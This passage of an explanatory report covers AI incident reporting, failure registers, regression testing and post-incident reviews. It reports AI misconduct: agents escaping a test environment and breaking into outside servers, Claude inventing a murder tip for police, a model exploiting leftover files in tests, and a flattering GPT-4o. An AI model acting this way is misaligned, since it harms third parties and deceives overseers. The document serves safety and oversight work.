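times as high as for the others. If the true share were 90%, the ratio would be about 2.1, and at 95% there would be no difference. People who win awards may not be typical, so the size of the extra risk is unknown. Some extra risk is plausible for a simple reason: an employer can't punish someone whose report it never hears about. The same reason makes it important that an internal channel keep names secret.

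AIWI advises insiders with a serious concern to see an independent lawyer before they use any channel. This protects the employee but can take time. It probably also discourages the people an internal channel serves best, who have only modest doubts, like the testers who told OpenAI in 2025 that a model felt slightly off.

### When staff talk to outside evaluators

A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 involved a group of outsiders whom whistleblower laws largely do not cover. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Around 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over their handling of confidential information.

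OpenAI and the three researchers give conflicting accounts of the dismissals. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI says that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak says he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep it possible to monitor AI systems, and the researchers say he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. If that is true, it is the kind of honest mistake that a just culture protects.

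In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Koch (2026) argue that the dismissals prove voluntary oversight fails, because a company can promise evaluators access and then punish the staff who provide it. Koch leads AIWI, so he is a campaigner on this question as well as an expert. Nolan (2026) is more cautious in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*. She notes that outsiders do not know exactly what the researchers shared, and cites a Bloomberg report that some of it concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company has good reason to protect.

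The law probably doesn't protect the researchers. Charlie Bullock, a policy specialist at the research group LawAI, wrote on X that existing law protects Californian whistleblowers who go to the government or raise a matter internally, but not those who go to private organisations or the press. He doubts that it should cover them, because if the law protected disclosures to every private group, an employee could hand a company's secrets to almost anyone who claimed an interest in safety.

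An evaluator that the company has invited in is a different case, because the evaluation depends on the company's employees sharing confidential information. A written agreement could list what they may show the evaluator and name someone to settle doubtful cases the same day. Employees who kept to the list would then have a defence, and the company could cite the list if it dismissed someone for sharing more.

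The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies that they feared the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. Those colleagues can't see the evidence either, so they have to guess what would happen if they raised a concern.

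## Tracking prompts that repeatedly break expected behaviour

On 12 October the insurer's assistant refused 30 requests for a stranger's address and granted the 31st. The misuse log records what the impostor did, but the engineers also want to know how often the assistant would make the same mistake for somebody else, and whether the fault will return after the next model update. They can find out by retesting the prompts in the insurer's failing-prompt register, which lists inputs that have made a model break its expected behaviour.

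### Why one bad answer is weak evidence

A language model writes its answer in small pieces and normally picks each piece at random, favouring the likelier ones. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. The model can therefore refuse a question at 10:04 and answer it with an address at 10:05. A single bad answer shows that the failure rate is above zero but not how high it is, and a single good answer is even less informative.

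In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four small models, 20 times each, at four temperatures. Each model treated between 18% and 28% of the requests inconsistently, for example by refusing in one run and partly helping in another. At temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely next token, the figure was still 5% to 12%. Larsen attributes this to rounding differences in the hardware and to errors by the grader, which was itself a language model. For Meta's Llama 3.1, the share of requests treated inconsistently was 32% with one grader and 27% with another.

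For Llama 3.1, a single run agreed with the verdict from repeated runs 92.5% of the time. That may be good enough for a survey of thousands of requests, but it is less reassuring for a register, where inputs are recorded because they produced unexpected responses and are more likely than most to be borderline. The models Larsen tested are also much smaller than those behind commercial chatbots, so the percentages may not apply to them.

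A prompt's failure rate depends on the whole system and can change when any part of it changes. A newer model can do worse on some tasks. *ReCatcher* (2025), a study of models that write code, found that GPT-4o handled missing imports (the lines that load other software) worse than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Tools can also affect the rate. Ezell and colleagues imagine a support agent that looks up a customer's past orders before giving advice, but falls back on generic advice when too many requests block the lookup. An engineer who tested the agent when there were few requests would not see the problem.

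OpenAI ran into this problem when it tried to predict faults by replaying old conversations. Williams and colleagues traced their largest errors mainly to differences between the test set-up and the live service. They estimate that if the two had matched perfectly, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They also found that a fault's rate often varied more while one model was in service than between successive models, although OpenAI was changing the system instructions over the same period.

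### From a bad answer to a register entry

The insurer's engineers take the impostor's question about the replacement card through nine steps:

1. Capture the input with its full setting.
2. Reproduce the failure on a copy of the system.
3. Estimate the failure rate. They replay the question 50 times, and the assistant gives out the address 6 times.
4. Remove private data.
5. Group the case with similar ones.
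6. Assign an owner.
7. Fix the fault. They add a line to the system instructions forbidding the assistant to reveal addresses.
8. Retest. The assistant gives out the address 0 times in 50.
9. Keep the input as a regression test, which they repeat after each change to check that the old failure has not returned.

The last message is rarely enough to reproduce a failure. Here 30 refusals came before it, and they may have affected the answer. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that an attacker can spread a harmful aim over several innocent-looking messages. A failure may also depend on what the assistant has stored in its memory, so the engineers need a copy of the memory as well as the whole conversation. Ezell and colleagues add the temperature, the random seed (the number that starts the sequence of random choices) and the state of each tool before and after the failure, such as the contents of a shopping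 basket.

Each run should start from a clean copy of the test environment. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes internal tests in which Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading files left over from earlier attempts. Agents are the hardest to replay because a faulty one could do real damage, such as deleting a database, on every run. Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools' replies. A grader then compared each simulated run with the real one and tried to tell them apart. At first it mistook the simulation for the real run only 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the second model the original transcript, a copy of the code, a store of past tool replies and read-only access to network services.

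A regression test may run for years after the company has deleted the original conversation, so it should not contain a real customer's details. The engineers replace the names, addresses and policy numbers with invented ones in the same format, then replay the case. If the failure disappears, one of the removed details was helping to cause it.

The owner must be able to change the part at fault. The insurer controls the instructions and the tools but not the model, so if the fault lies in the model, the owner reports it to the developer and arranges a stopgap. Anthropic says it works best for one team to maintain the shared testing software while product teams and specialists write most of the tests.

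### How many clean runs a fix needs

The failure rate was 12% in the first 50 runs, but with a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 24%.

After the fix there were no failures. If the fix had done nothing, all six failures in the 100 runs would have fallen in the first 50 only about 1.3% of the time, so it very probably helped. But it may not have helped enough. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of 50 clean runs is (1 − *p*)^50. The highest rate that would still produce such a result at least 5% of the time is

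*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

This is the upper limit at 95% confidence, which is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs. OpenAI uses the same relationship when it notes that a fault with a rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples.

| Clean runs in a row | The true rate could still be as high as | Leaks a day, if people ask 1,000 times a day |
|---|---|---|
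| 50 | 5.8% | 58 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every ten days |

To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the engineers need about 3,000 runs without a single failure. A fix that lowers the true rate to 0.05%, half the target, will still fail at least once in 3,000 runs 78% of the time. With exactly one failure, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 0.16%, and the team has to run more tests or accept a weaker claim.

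Nobody can read 3,000 answers carefully, so software has to mark them. A simple program can check for the address leak by searching each answer for the invented address. Anthropic recommends fixed checks of this kind wherever possible, and language models as graders where the task needs judgement. Any grader can be wrong, so someone should read a sample of the passes as well as the failures. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench until a researcher found faults in the test. For example, the grader had rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991. The model scored 95% after the faults were fixed and the set-up was made less restrictive.

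A low success rate per attempt also protects less than it seems to, because an attacker can keep trying. At 12%, someone who asks ten times has a 72% chance of getting an address. At 0.1%, an attacker who uses a script to ask 1,000 times has a 63% chance. The insurer therefore needs to limit attempts as well as improve the answer.

It also needs a control outside the model. On the afternoon of the leak, its engineers limited the search tool to the signed-in customer's own record. While that limit works, the assistant can't reveal another customer's address from the database, however badly it answers. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend the same arrangement for AI agents generally, where the model proposes an action and separate software allows or blocks it. Engineers can check such software with ordinary tests, and they need thousands of runs only where safety depends on the model's own behaviour.

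### Grouping failures by meaning

Other customers may have asked versions of the replacement-card question that a search for "replacement card" would not find. One may have asked which address a renewal letter would go to, and another may have asked in Spanish.

Software can group such cases by meaning. A model called an embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists:

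similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

Real lists contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the card question is (0.8, 0.6) and the letter question is (0.6, 0.8), their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A question about flood cover at (0.8, −0.6) has a similarity to the card question of 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, so the engineers would look at the letter question first.

Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, tested whether programs could match new press reports to the incidents they describe, which editors of the AI Incident Database do by hand. They trained several programs on three-quarters of the database's 3,805 reports, which covered 815 incidents, and tested them on 475 others. Given a report's title and description, the best program put the right incident among its top three suggestions 98.2% of the time, compared with 58.4%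 for a standard keyword search with the full text. With titles alone, the best program's score fell to 77.2%, which suggests that a register should store a sentence or two on what went wrong along with the input.

A company should expect lower accuracy on its own failures. Two newspaper stories about the same accident usually share a place, a company and a date, but two prompts with the same underlying fault may share nothing obvious. The test also used only reports that belonged to a known incident. When a report describes something new, the program still ranks the old incidents, so a person has to decide whether the top result actually matches. The top-three score rose from 92.1% to 95.3% as the training data grew, but it dropped to 88.3% along the way, although Russo and colleagues describe the improvement as steady.

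Incidents described in similar words can also have different causes. Ezell and colleagues mention two crashes of the same kind of self-driving car, with similar injuries. In one the car braked unexpectedly, and in the other it misread a stop sign. A program that compares descriptions might well group them together, although they need different repairs. The software should propose groups, and an engineer should confirm that one fix could plausibly cover every case in a group.

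### Turning one failure into many tests

Blocking the phrase "replacement card" would quickly stop the leak in every retest of the original question, but an impostor could ask about a letter instead, and honest customers could no longer order a card.

To catch this, the engineers write variations on the original. They change the wording, the pretext and the language, spread the request over several messages, and ask for a phone number instead of an address. They also add requests that the assistant should grant. Anthropic learned to do this while teaching Claude when to search the web. A test set of only questions that need a search would reward a model for always searching, so the team included questions Claude should answer from what it already knows.

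With invented results, the insurer's tests might look like this:

| Test (50 runs each) | Before any fix | Phrase blocked | New instruction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks: original wording | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaks: same question in other words | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Leaks: other pretexts, such as a refund cheque | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Leaks: other languages | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Honest customers wrongly refused a new card | 0 | 43 | 2 |

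The new instruction works much better than the blocked phrase, although the two fixes look equally good in the first row. The new instruction still sometimes fails in other languages.

The same problem occurs in automatic repair of ordinary software. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) examined language models that fix bugs and sorted the failed repairs by cause. Of these failed repairs, 23.7% passed every supplied test but were still wrong. One model deleted a check on whether a file existed instead of correcting it, and no test covered the case where the file did exist. The insurer can guard against this by hiding some of the variations from the people who write the fix and running them only at the end.

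A language model can write hundreds of variations in minutes, but a person should decide the right answer to each. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) shows the risk of leaving that decision to the model. The researchers planted 60,780 faults in 145 past changes to software, then had language models write tests for the faulty code. For between 8.4% and 16.9% of the faults, the models wrote a test that treated the faulty behaviour as correct, which was more common than writing a test that exposed the fault. An engineer who later repairs such a fault will see the test fail and may undo the repair.

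### Tests built from real use

A register that relies on complaints will miss faults nobody reports. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI looks for these faults in past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data. OpenAI uses language models to pick out conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and then to judge whether ChatGPT caused the change. In one case, a user asked for a small program to delete selected data from a spreadsheet. The request was ambiguous, but ChatGPT didn't ask what the user meant or suggest a backup. It supplied code that deleted entire rows.

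Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models. Software then clusters the cases into themes, which differ between model versions. Compared with GPT-4o's faults, GPT-5's more often concerned tone and less often involved untrue statements. Each theme can become a group in the register, with real examples to build tests from.

The method can miss failures that please the user, as the flattering version of GPT-4o seemed to please the small group who tried it first. Random checks have to cover those cases.

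A small deployer may have too few conversations to search. It can start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, which Anthropic considers enough early on, when each change to a system tends to have a large effect. It could also use conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these with each of three GPT-5 models. In 63.9% of cases, the results correctly predicted which of two models would do better in real use, compared with 50% by chance. Their forecasts of individual rates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent traffic.

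### Running the tests after every change

The insurer should repeat its regression tests whenever something that could affect the answers changes. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists changes to the model, the prompt templates and the way the system ranks retrieved documents, as well as major updates to those documents. The wording of the answers may differ, as long as no new errors, leaks or weaker refusals appear. Anthropic advises software teams that use its coding agent to run their tests on a schedule as well, and to hold back a configuration change if the results get worse. Scheduled runs also help when another company hosts the model, because the model may change without the insurer doing anything.

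Deciding whether an update has made an AI system worse is harder than in ordinary software, where one failed test usually means a fault. If a register holds 200 inputs, each with a remaining failure rate of 1%, a team that runs each input once will see at least one failure 87% of the time, even when nothing has changed. A rule that blocked every update after a single failure would therefore block most updates, and staff would soon start bypassing it.

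Looking only at the total has the opposite fault, because it can hide a serious decline in one area. Suppose an update raises the passes from 360 to 368 out of 400, while passes on the 20 tests about addresses fall from 19 to 12. The assistant has become more dangerous even though its total has improved. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) uses groups of related tests on which the system performs consistently. After a change, the program runs a few tests from each group, compares how the system handles them with how it did before, and ranks the groups by how likely they are to have got worse. The team can then focus its limited testing on the highest-ranked groups. On software-repair tasks, this found the groups that had got worse sooner than checking in random order did, though that is a weak comparison. The method also requires detailed logs of what the system did at each step.

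Anthropic expects regression tests to pass nearly 100% of the time. The insurer's foreign-language variations still fail 3 times in 50, so they are not ready for the regression set. They belong on the list of open faults, with an owner and a date.

### Reports from outsiders

Many of the best entries come from people outside the company. Anthropic takes reports of security flaws through a form, pays for some discoveries through the bounty company HackerOne, and has an email address where users can report jailbreaks and other safety problems. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety and abuse problems that don't count as security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine, the bounty does not pay for jailbreaks that produce only rude language or easily found information. OpenAI also runs narrower contests. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000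 to the first accepted applicant to find a single prompt that made the model answer all five of the contest's biological safety questions.

Bounties favour faults that are severe and easy to repeat. Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches Safety Bug Bounty to Catch AI Abuse* reports that OpenAI expects submitted attacks on agents to work about half the time. This rule saves staff from investigating flukes, but it would exclude a fault like the insurer's 12% leak, which an impostor would probably manage to exploit within ten tries. A company can set a high bar for paying a bounty and a much lower one for adding a fault to its register.

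Researchers who find a flaw often don't know where to report it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper led by Shayne Longpre of MIT, proposed a standard report form, reporting programmes that protect researchers legally, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, turned much of this into working software after consulting 49 experts. The 12 existing reporting systems they compared had forms with 7 to 53 fields, and only three allowed anonymous reports. Most of the 12 asked for the model's name but not its version or how the person accessed it, details a developer needs to reproduce the fault.

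Longpre and colleagues' form for reporting flaws has six required fields and up to 30 in all. It begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. A yes to the last question stops the normal process and directs the person to the proper authorities, because possessing the evidence can be a crime. For other flaws, the software produces a machine-readable report in a standard format, which the person can keep or send to several developers, databases and security agencies at once. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads people to report more flaws.

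Researchers, like the customer who sent the insurer screenshots of a leak, need a promise that the company won't punish them for looking for flaws. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, complained that AI companies discourage independent work by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose safety flaws. According to CyberScoop, the US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would stop seeking criminal charges over good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard promise that companies can choose to adopt, which authorises good-faith testing of AI systems and protects the testers legally.

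### Who may see the register

An attacker who obtained a complete register would have a list of inputs that work, their success rates, and the faults the company has not yet fixed. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collecting reports of flaws in one place creates a target, which is one reason their software does not store reports centrally.

Most staff don't need to see the prompts. A manager can follow progress from the type of failure, the product, the failure rate, the owner and the status. Engineers working on a fault need the full text, but testing software can run a prompt and return only the number of failures. Only a few named specialists should have access to prompts that draw out dangerous knowledge, such as help with a biological weapon.

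Secrecy, though, makes clerks and analysts who have never heard of the replacement-card trick less likely to recognise it in a transcript. The same trick may also work at a bank that uses the same model, so the insurer should tell the developer at once, without waiting for its own fix. Developers have their own reasons for silence, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when several models could have the same weakness.

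A company can ease the conflict by keeping an input secret until it has a fix, then describing the general pattern. If the input is already circulating on social media, hiding it protects almost nobody, and the repair becomes more urgent. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems and found that only Google and CERT, a US centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, asked whether the person reporting a flaw had already made it public.

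Some tests should also be kept from the people who train the model. If a developer trains a model on the exact inputs in the register, the training may correct its responses to those inputs without removing the underlying fault. The tests will then pass even though new wordings still trigger the fault.

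## Turning records into changes

Hospitals began to copy aviation's reporting systems around 2000. By the late 2010s, staff in England were sending more than two million reports a year to a national database. Researchers have since studied whether such reports made patients safer, and most of their findings are discouraging.

### What hospitals learned from millions of reports

The clearest evidence comes from *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, published in 2012 by the office of the inspector general of the US health department. Doctors had read the medical records of a random sample of patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme, who left hospital in October 2008. They looked for cases in which care had harmed the patient, so the count did not depend on anyone reporting the harm. The office then asked the hospitals what they had done about 293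 of these events.

| Stage | Events | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Care harmed a patient | 293 | |
| Staff reported the event | 40 | 14% |
| The hospital investigated | 28 | 70% |
| The hospital changed a policy or practice | 5 | 18% |

Fewer than 2% of the events led to a change. That figure makes the hospitals look slightly worse than they were, because the doctors thought better care could have prevented fewer than half of the harms they found. Still, staff did not report most of the events. Hospitals investigated the reported events fairly reliably, but most of those investigations did not lead to a change.

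Hospital managers said staff had not regarded most of the missing events as something to report. A short list of reportable events, with examples, might have helped more than a promise not to punish anyone, which would have made little difference.

The same office's 2025 follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, covered patients discharged in October 2018. Capturing half is much better than capturing 14%, though differences in method may explain some of the gain. Hospitals still investigated few of the events they captured and made improvements after even fewer.

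*How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed 43 studies. Eight compared incident reporting with other ways of finding errors, such as reading patients' records, and provided no strong evidence that reporting was better. The other 35 looked at what reporting had changed. Some hospitals had improved a procedure or a piece of equipment after reports about it, but there was little evidence that patients came to less harm or that managers had changed the conditions that made errors likely. Many of the studies had weak designs, so reporting may have benefits that they did not detect.

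Carl Macrae, who had studied how airlines investigate safety problems, argued in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that health services copied the visible parts of aviation's system, the forms and databases, but left out the people who made the system work. In an airline, a small team of specialists reads the reports, picks out the few that reveal something new, and gets other departments to investigate and act. Hospitals came to treat the number of reports as an achievement and had too few people to deal with them.

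Under England's 2015 rules, a hospital had to investigate every event above a certain level of harm, normally within 60 working days. Staff had so many investigations that they rushed them and produced many similar reports. The Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, published in 2022, dropped the general threshold. Each organisation now writes a plan setting out which kinds of event it will investigate in depth, based on how much it expects to learn. It must still investigate some events, including deaths probably due to problems in care. For others it can use a quicker method, such as a structured discussion among the staff involved. The case for this change is based more on experience of the old system than on measured results from the new one.

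An AI company has a different problem at the first step, because its software stores conversations whether or not anyone reports them, but it has the same shortage of people who can investigate. If it received 10,000 flags a month, it could fully analyse only the severe cases and the near misses that reveal a new way for the system to fail, and count the rest.

### How to analyse one event

An investigator first builds a timeline from records made at the time and notes beside each entry who knew about it. She then looks for causes. For each possible cause, she can ask whether its absence would have prevented the event or made it less severe. The answer will usually be yes for several of them.

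Many companies ask investigators for "the root cause", and a popular way to find it is to ask "why?" five times. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) criticises the name for suggesting that an accident has only one cause. The answer depends on where the investigator starts and when she stops. For example, two investigators might look into how the insurer's assistant gave an impostor a policyholder's address. One asks why the assistant answered, finds that its instructions did not mention addresses, learns that the person who wrote them had not thought of it, and recommends a reminder. The other asks why the assistant could look up the address at all. She finds that its search tool covered every policyholder, that nobody had questioned this, and that management had launched the product before the privacy review was finished. Both explanations are true,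 but the second leads to much better repairs.

An investigator needs to look for causes in the organisation as well as in the technology. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that companies keep the records this requires, including records of design changes after release, intended safeguards, accepted risks, and who approved what. An investigator who has only the transcripts will probably blame the model, because the transcripts don't show the organisation's decisions.

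### The false tip to Philadelphia's police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by the company's AI agents on real websites, including running commands on a server through a software flaw and getting round a fee for data. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police an invented tip about a murder.

102.5 The Bone's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), an ABC News report on a radio station's website, supplies most of the timeline:

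| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Before 18 July | Anthropic gives the model a task: invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The instructions forbid logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive. They do not forbid submitting forms. | The staff who set up the task |
| 18 July, 11:27 p.m. | On a police page about an unsolved murder, the model fills in the tip form. It claims to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene. | Apparently nobody |
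| Afterwards | The tip is marked as spam and never reaches a detective. | Apparently nobody |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds the transcript. | Anthropic |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police. | Anthropic and the police |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report. | The public |

Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". Сизов (2026) writes in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* that the company found the October cases during a review it had begun in July. So it discovered the tip by going back through old records, and no alarm from its monitoring at the time had led anyone to it.

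Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of such incidents into three groups. System factors are choices in the agent's design and training, including its standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors belong to the particular task, the tools available for it and the information the agent meets. Cognitive errors are failures in one of four steps: observing the relevant facts, understanding them, deciding what to do, and doing it. The last group describes behaviour, and Ezell and colleagues do not assume that an agent thinks as a person does. Applied to the tip, the framework gives something like this:

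| Group | What probably contributed | What could be changed |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training had not prepared the model well enough for work on live websites. | Training |
| Context: task | The model had to invent tasks and perform them, and nothing in its instructions ruled out sending a form. | The instructions |
| Context: tools | The browser could submit forms to real organisations. | The browser's permissions, or saved copies of pages in place of live ones |
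| Context: information | The page contained no description of a suspect, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out. | Nothing, since the page belongs to the police |
| Cognitive: understanding or decision | The model either did not treat the form as leading to real detectives, or did and sent an invented statement anyway. | Depends on which it was |
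| Cognitive: action | None. The form went through as intended. | |

An investigator would most want to settle the question in the fifth row. If the model mistook the page for an exercise, it needs better information about where it is. Making up a witness statement after recognising a real murder inquiry is a more serious fault. The reasoning the model wrote before it acted might contain a clue.

Filling in the table also guards against fixing only the most obvious gap, the missing rule about forms. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions a separate case in which a Claude model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. If that model had been told to stop, another instruction would not have prevented that case. Removing the browser's ability to send forms would have prevented both cases.

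The framework covers why an agent went wrong but has no group for the organisation's part in the incident. Separate rows are needed for why nobody noticed for ten weeks, who approved the use of live websites, and why nine days passed between the discovery and the call to the police.

Anthropic's main response was to switch off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these", in the words Bot Mutiny quotes. It also said it was changing its training, and it notified each government agency involved. The internet cutoff is unusual because it has a condition for ending, but that condition means little unless someone defines "reliably" in advance. Staff could plant harmless copies of such behaviour among ordinary transcripts and require the monitoring to find, say, 95% of them.

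### Checking the search itself

Anthropic had already found that summer that a search of its records could easily miss an incident. In July it reported three incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the first review missed a fourth, which came to light in August. All four took place in tests built by the same partner. The model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. The first review covered about 141,000 transcripts. Because there were so many and the company wanted to publish quickly, it relied on AI agents to find the relevant ones. The agents missed a set from tests that also had internet access, and staff noticed it only when they gathered the transcripts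 for METR, the outside evaluator.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

Finding the known cases again is a sensible check, and companies should do it more often. But there were only four, and a search that catches just half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The people who designed the search also knew what those four looked like, so it may be worse at finding other kinds of break-in. A search for break-ins also will not necessarily find a false witness statement, which nobody at the company had found when it published these results on 9 September.

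The episode is also an argument for outside review. Although METR did not find the fourth incident, having to hand over a complete set of transcripts led Anthropic to discover that its own set was incomplete.

### The flattering model

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users within days of releasing it, so detection after release went fairly well. The more interesting part of its published review covers what people knew before release.

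OpenAI had relevant knowledge in several places, but none of it could stop a launch. The expert testers whose unease the company set aside had mostly objected to the model's tone and style and did not name flattery as the problem. Other staff had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time. Company researchers were studying related subjects, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not part of the release process. OpenAI's written standard for its models also discouraged flattery.

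The problem also had several technical causes. The update combined changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked good separately. One of them rewarded the model during training when users clicked "thumbs up". OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. An investigator who insisted on a single root cause might have removed only the thumbs-up signal, without adding a test of how the next set of harmless-looking changes would behave in combination.

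The company's first repair was a change to the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night, which reduced the problem while engineers prepared to restore the old version. The full withdrawal took about 24 hours. OpenAI then promised to:

- treat faults such as deception or an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the numbers look good;
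- add tests for flattery to the release process;
- let volunteers try some updates early and comment on them;
- announce even small updates and publish their known limitations.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published in August 2025, reports a partial check of whether flattery had fallen since GPT-4o. On a test where lower scores are better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052. In early measurements on real traffic, flattery was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI produced these figures with its own grader, but they compare flattery before and after the change of model.

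The first promise is the most important one and the hardest to check from outside. Checking it would require knowing how often testers have objected since then, and whether their objections ever delayed a launch with good numbers. Outsiders also can't fully check the referral criteria that OpenAI rewrote after Tumbler Ridge, because they can read the new rule but can't compare decisions made before and after the change. A company could publish the number of launches it delayed on qualitative grounds without revealing anything about the products.

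### Three faults that users noticed first

In August 2025, people began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces this to three separate faults in the systems that run the model:

1. From 5 August, some requests to one model, Sonnet 4, went to servers set up for much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of its requests. A routine change in how the company spread its traffic raised the figure, which reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August.
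2. From 25 August, a wrong setting made some models occasionally insert out-of-place text, such as Thai characters in an English answer.
3. In late August, new code for choosing the next word triggered a hidden fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips.

Early complaints looked like the usual ones, and Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August. Suppose, for illustration, that one good answer in 1,000 draws a complaint, and one bad answer in 50. When 0.8% of answers are bad, the complaint rate rises from 1 to about 1.15 per 1,000, which is easy to mistake for normal variation. By the time the rate reaches an alarming 4 per 1,000, about 16% of answers are bad, twenty times the earlier share.

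Sorting the complaints by server type would have helped more than counting them, and might have exposed the first fault while it was small. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong kind of server, later ones were likely to go there too, so some people got one bad answer after another while others saw nothing wrong. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. The company admits it had no clear way to connect complaints to its recent changes.

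Anthropic's tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final answer still scores well. Privacy rules added to the delay because engineers could not freely read conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. This protected those users but hid many of the failures.

The history of the third fault begins in December 2024, when engineers noticed that the system sometimes dropped the most likely next word and added a workaround. In August 2025 they found what they took to be the underlying cause, a mismatch between two levels of numerical precision, so they corrected it and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been masking another fault, in a shortcut for finding the most likely words, which then began to affect users. A company should therefore test the removal of an old safeguard as it would any other change. It also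 helps to record what each workaround is for, and to suspect that it may be doing something else as well.

Anthropic corrected the routing from 4 September and reversed the other two changes between 2 and 12 September. It replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact method that is slightly less efficient, and added a test for out-of-place characters to its release process. It also planned to run more sensitive tests continuously on the live service. Its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), records that the fixes were in place on 12 September and the incident was closed on 17 September, after five days of monitoring.

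That is more checking than most published reviews describe, though some of it could not be conclusive. Engineers never reproduced the third fault on Sonnet 4, so they reversed the change there as a precaution and had no failing case to confirm the repair. The company published no dates or named owners for its planned better tests, and it asked users to keep sending complaints because it expected to need them.

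### Strong and weak corrective actions

A corrective action needs an owner, a deadline and a check that it worked. Some actions are much more likely to work than others, and safety engineers have long preferred removing a hazard to warning people about it. The US National Patient Safety Foundation adapted this idea for hospitals in *RCA2* (2015), drawing on a scheme from veterans' hospitals. *RCA2* divides actions into stronger, intermediate and weaker ones, and advises that every investigation produce at least one stronger or intermediate action.

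The table adapts the ranking to AI systems. The hospital scheme has no equivalent of instructions to a model, so their position in the table is a judgement.

| Strength | Type of action | Example from the insurer |
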